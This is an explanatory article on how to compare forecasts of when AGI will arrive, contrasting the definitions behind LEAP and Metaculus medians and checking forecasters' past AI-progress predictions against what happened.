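| Forecast | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Median |
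|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that a system on sale beats the 90th percentile at 90% of non-physical tasks in every such job, at up to five times the human cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
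| Metaculus, easier | One system passes four tests that are easy for a graduate | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
| FutureSearch tracker | AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply | Up to April 2026 | One per forecaster |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | "Full automation" | November 2026 | 2040 |
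| State of AI Report | "AGI" | 2026 | 2027 |

### How to compare two forecasts

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition cause some of the disagreement about AGI dates but not all of it. Even people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, a reader can take these steps:

1. Find the original question and the date of the forecast. Check whether the figure is a median or an average, and whether it depends on a condition.
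2. Write down which people the machine has to match or beat.
3. Write down which tasks count, what share of them the machine must do, and whether they include physical work.
4. Look for a cost limit.
5. Decide what kind of event it is. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a system having an ability, organisations using it, and society changing as a result.
6. Convert whatever arithmetic can handle, such as conditions and cost limits.
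7. Judge whether the differences that remain make one bar clearly harder. If they can't plausibly account for the rest of the gap, the forecasters disagree about the facts.

The LEAP experts' forecast and the forecast for the harder Metaculus question are good ones to compare because their medians are almost 20 years apart and both have written criteria.

| | LEAP experts | Metaculus, harder question |
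|---|---|---|
| People | 90th percentile of professionals in each job | At least some humans |
| Tasks | Non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job | A fixed list of tests |
| Share | 90% of tasks in each job | All the tests |
| Physical work | No | Some robotics |
| Cost limit | Five times human labour | None |
| Event | The system is on sale and most panelists call it AGI | Somebody builds, tests and announces it |
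| Median | 2050, if before 2100 | November 2030 |

Removing LEAP's condition moves its median from 2050 to about 2057. Removing the cost limit as well would bring the date forward to about 2055 if the first system with the required ability costs 50 times as much as people. That system's price would have to fall tenfold to meet the limit, which takes 2.1 years if prices fall threefold a year, as in the earlier example.

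LEAP's experts also answered a few months before the Metaculus figure. The Metaculus median fell by two and a half years over about a year, so the experts' forecast might have fallen by another year or so in those few months, to 2054. This adjustment is a guess, but it is better than comparing forecasts from different months without adjusting.

These conversions widen the gap to about 23 years. Most of the increase comes from the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which is easy to overlook in a headline.

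There is no common scale for weighing the differences in people and tasks. LEAP's bar is harder to clear in most respects, because a system could pass every Metaculus test and still be worse than a good tax lawyer at tax law. But Metaculus requires robotics and LEAP doesn't, which narrows the difference in difficulty.

The Metaculus forecasters' expectations about jobs can help us judge how much of the 23 years this explains. In a separate question, their median forecast was that 39.7% of the US population would be in work five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today. If AGI arrives in late 2030, that means a third of employment will have disappeared by late 2035. AI would presumably have to be very good at a lot of non-physical work by then. LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive before 2100.

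So most of the gap is probably disagreement about facts. The evidence for this is weak, because only 28 people answered the employment question and they may not be typical of the 1,900 who forecast the date. LEAP's definition also requires AI to meet its conditions in every occupation, so someone could expect huge job losses and still put the date decades away because of one or two occupations. A forecaster could check for this by asking LEAP's experts when AI will meet the conditions in half of the occupations.

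Some other pairs of forecasts need almost no conversion. LEAP's superforecasters answered the same question as its experts and gave a median of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' median. The AI Futures Model's forecasters think AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That event is close to the one LEAP asked about, so wording can't explain much of the difference between the forecasts.

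Erdil and Kokotajlo also gave forecasts for the same event. Patel asked both for the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They disagree about whether AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data could improve themselves many times over. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak to justify a high probability. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research might bring their forecasts closer, but more precise wording of the question wouldn't.

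### Check the precise forecasts first

Nobody can score the long-range AGI forecasts yet, but many of the same people have made predictions that can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such predictions, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with the results.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
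|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
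| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers at top conferences, was about 28 years too late. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, was little better. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

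Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a reader would have done well to assume that anything these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can mean that a large one will soon follow.

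This record is a reason to suspect that LEAP's date for AGI is too late. In the same survey, the experts' median date for an AI system that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2030. When the survey began, the longest tasks that AI could complete at that reliability took 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached three hours and six minutes, close to the 3.4 hours that the experts expected by the end of the year. Todd predicted six hours by the end of the year and considers that on track. If he is right, reaching eight hours will then take less than half a doubling, and 2030 looks years too late.

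It is less clear how far to move the AGI date. Forecasters made their worst mistakes about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but LEAP's definition covers every non-physical job. They correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Moving every date earlier by the same proportion would have made those predictions wrong.

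A precise forecast can still be badly wrong, but people can see the error and correct the next forecast. The State of AI Report graded ten of its predictions from 2025 as two hits, three misses and five partial hits, so even fairly specific predictions leave room for argument. The forecast "AGI 2027" leaves much more room. A version that outsiders could grade might say that by December 31, 2027, an AI system on public sale will do at least 90% of the tasks in each of ten named office jobs better than the median worker in that job, for no more than the worker's wage, as graded by judges who don't know who did the work. This version would omit much of what people mean by AGI, and the forecasters would have to pay for the test.
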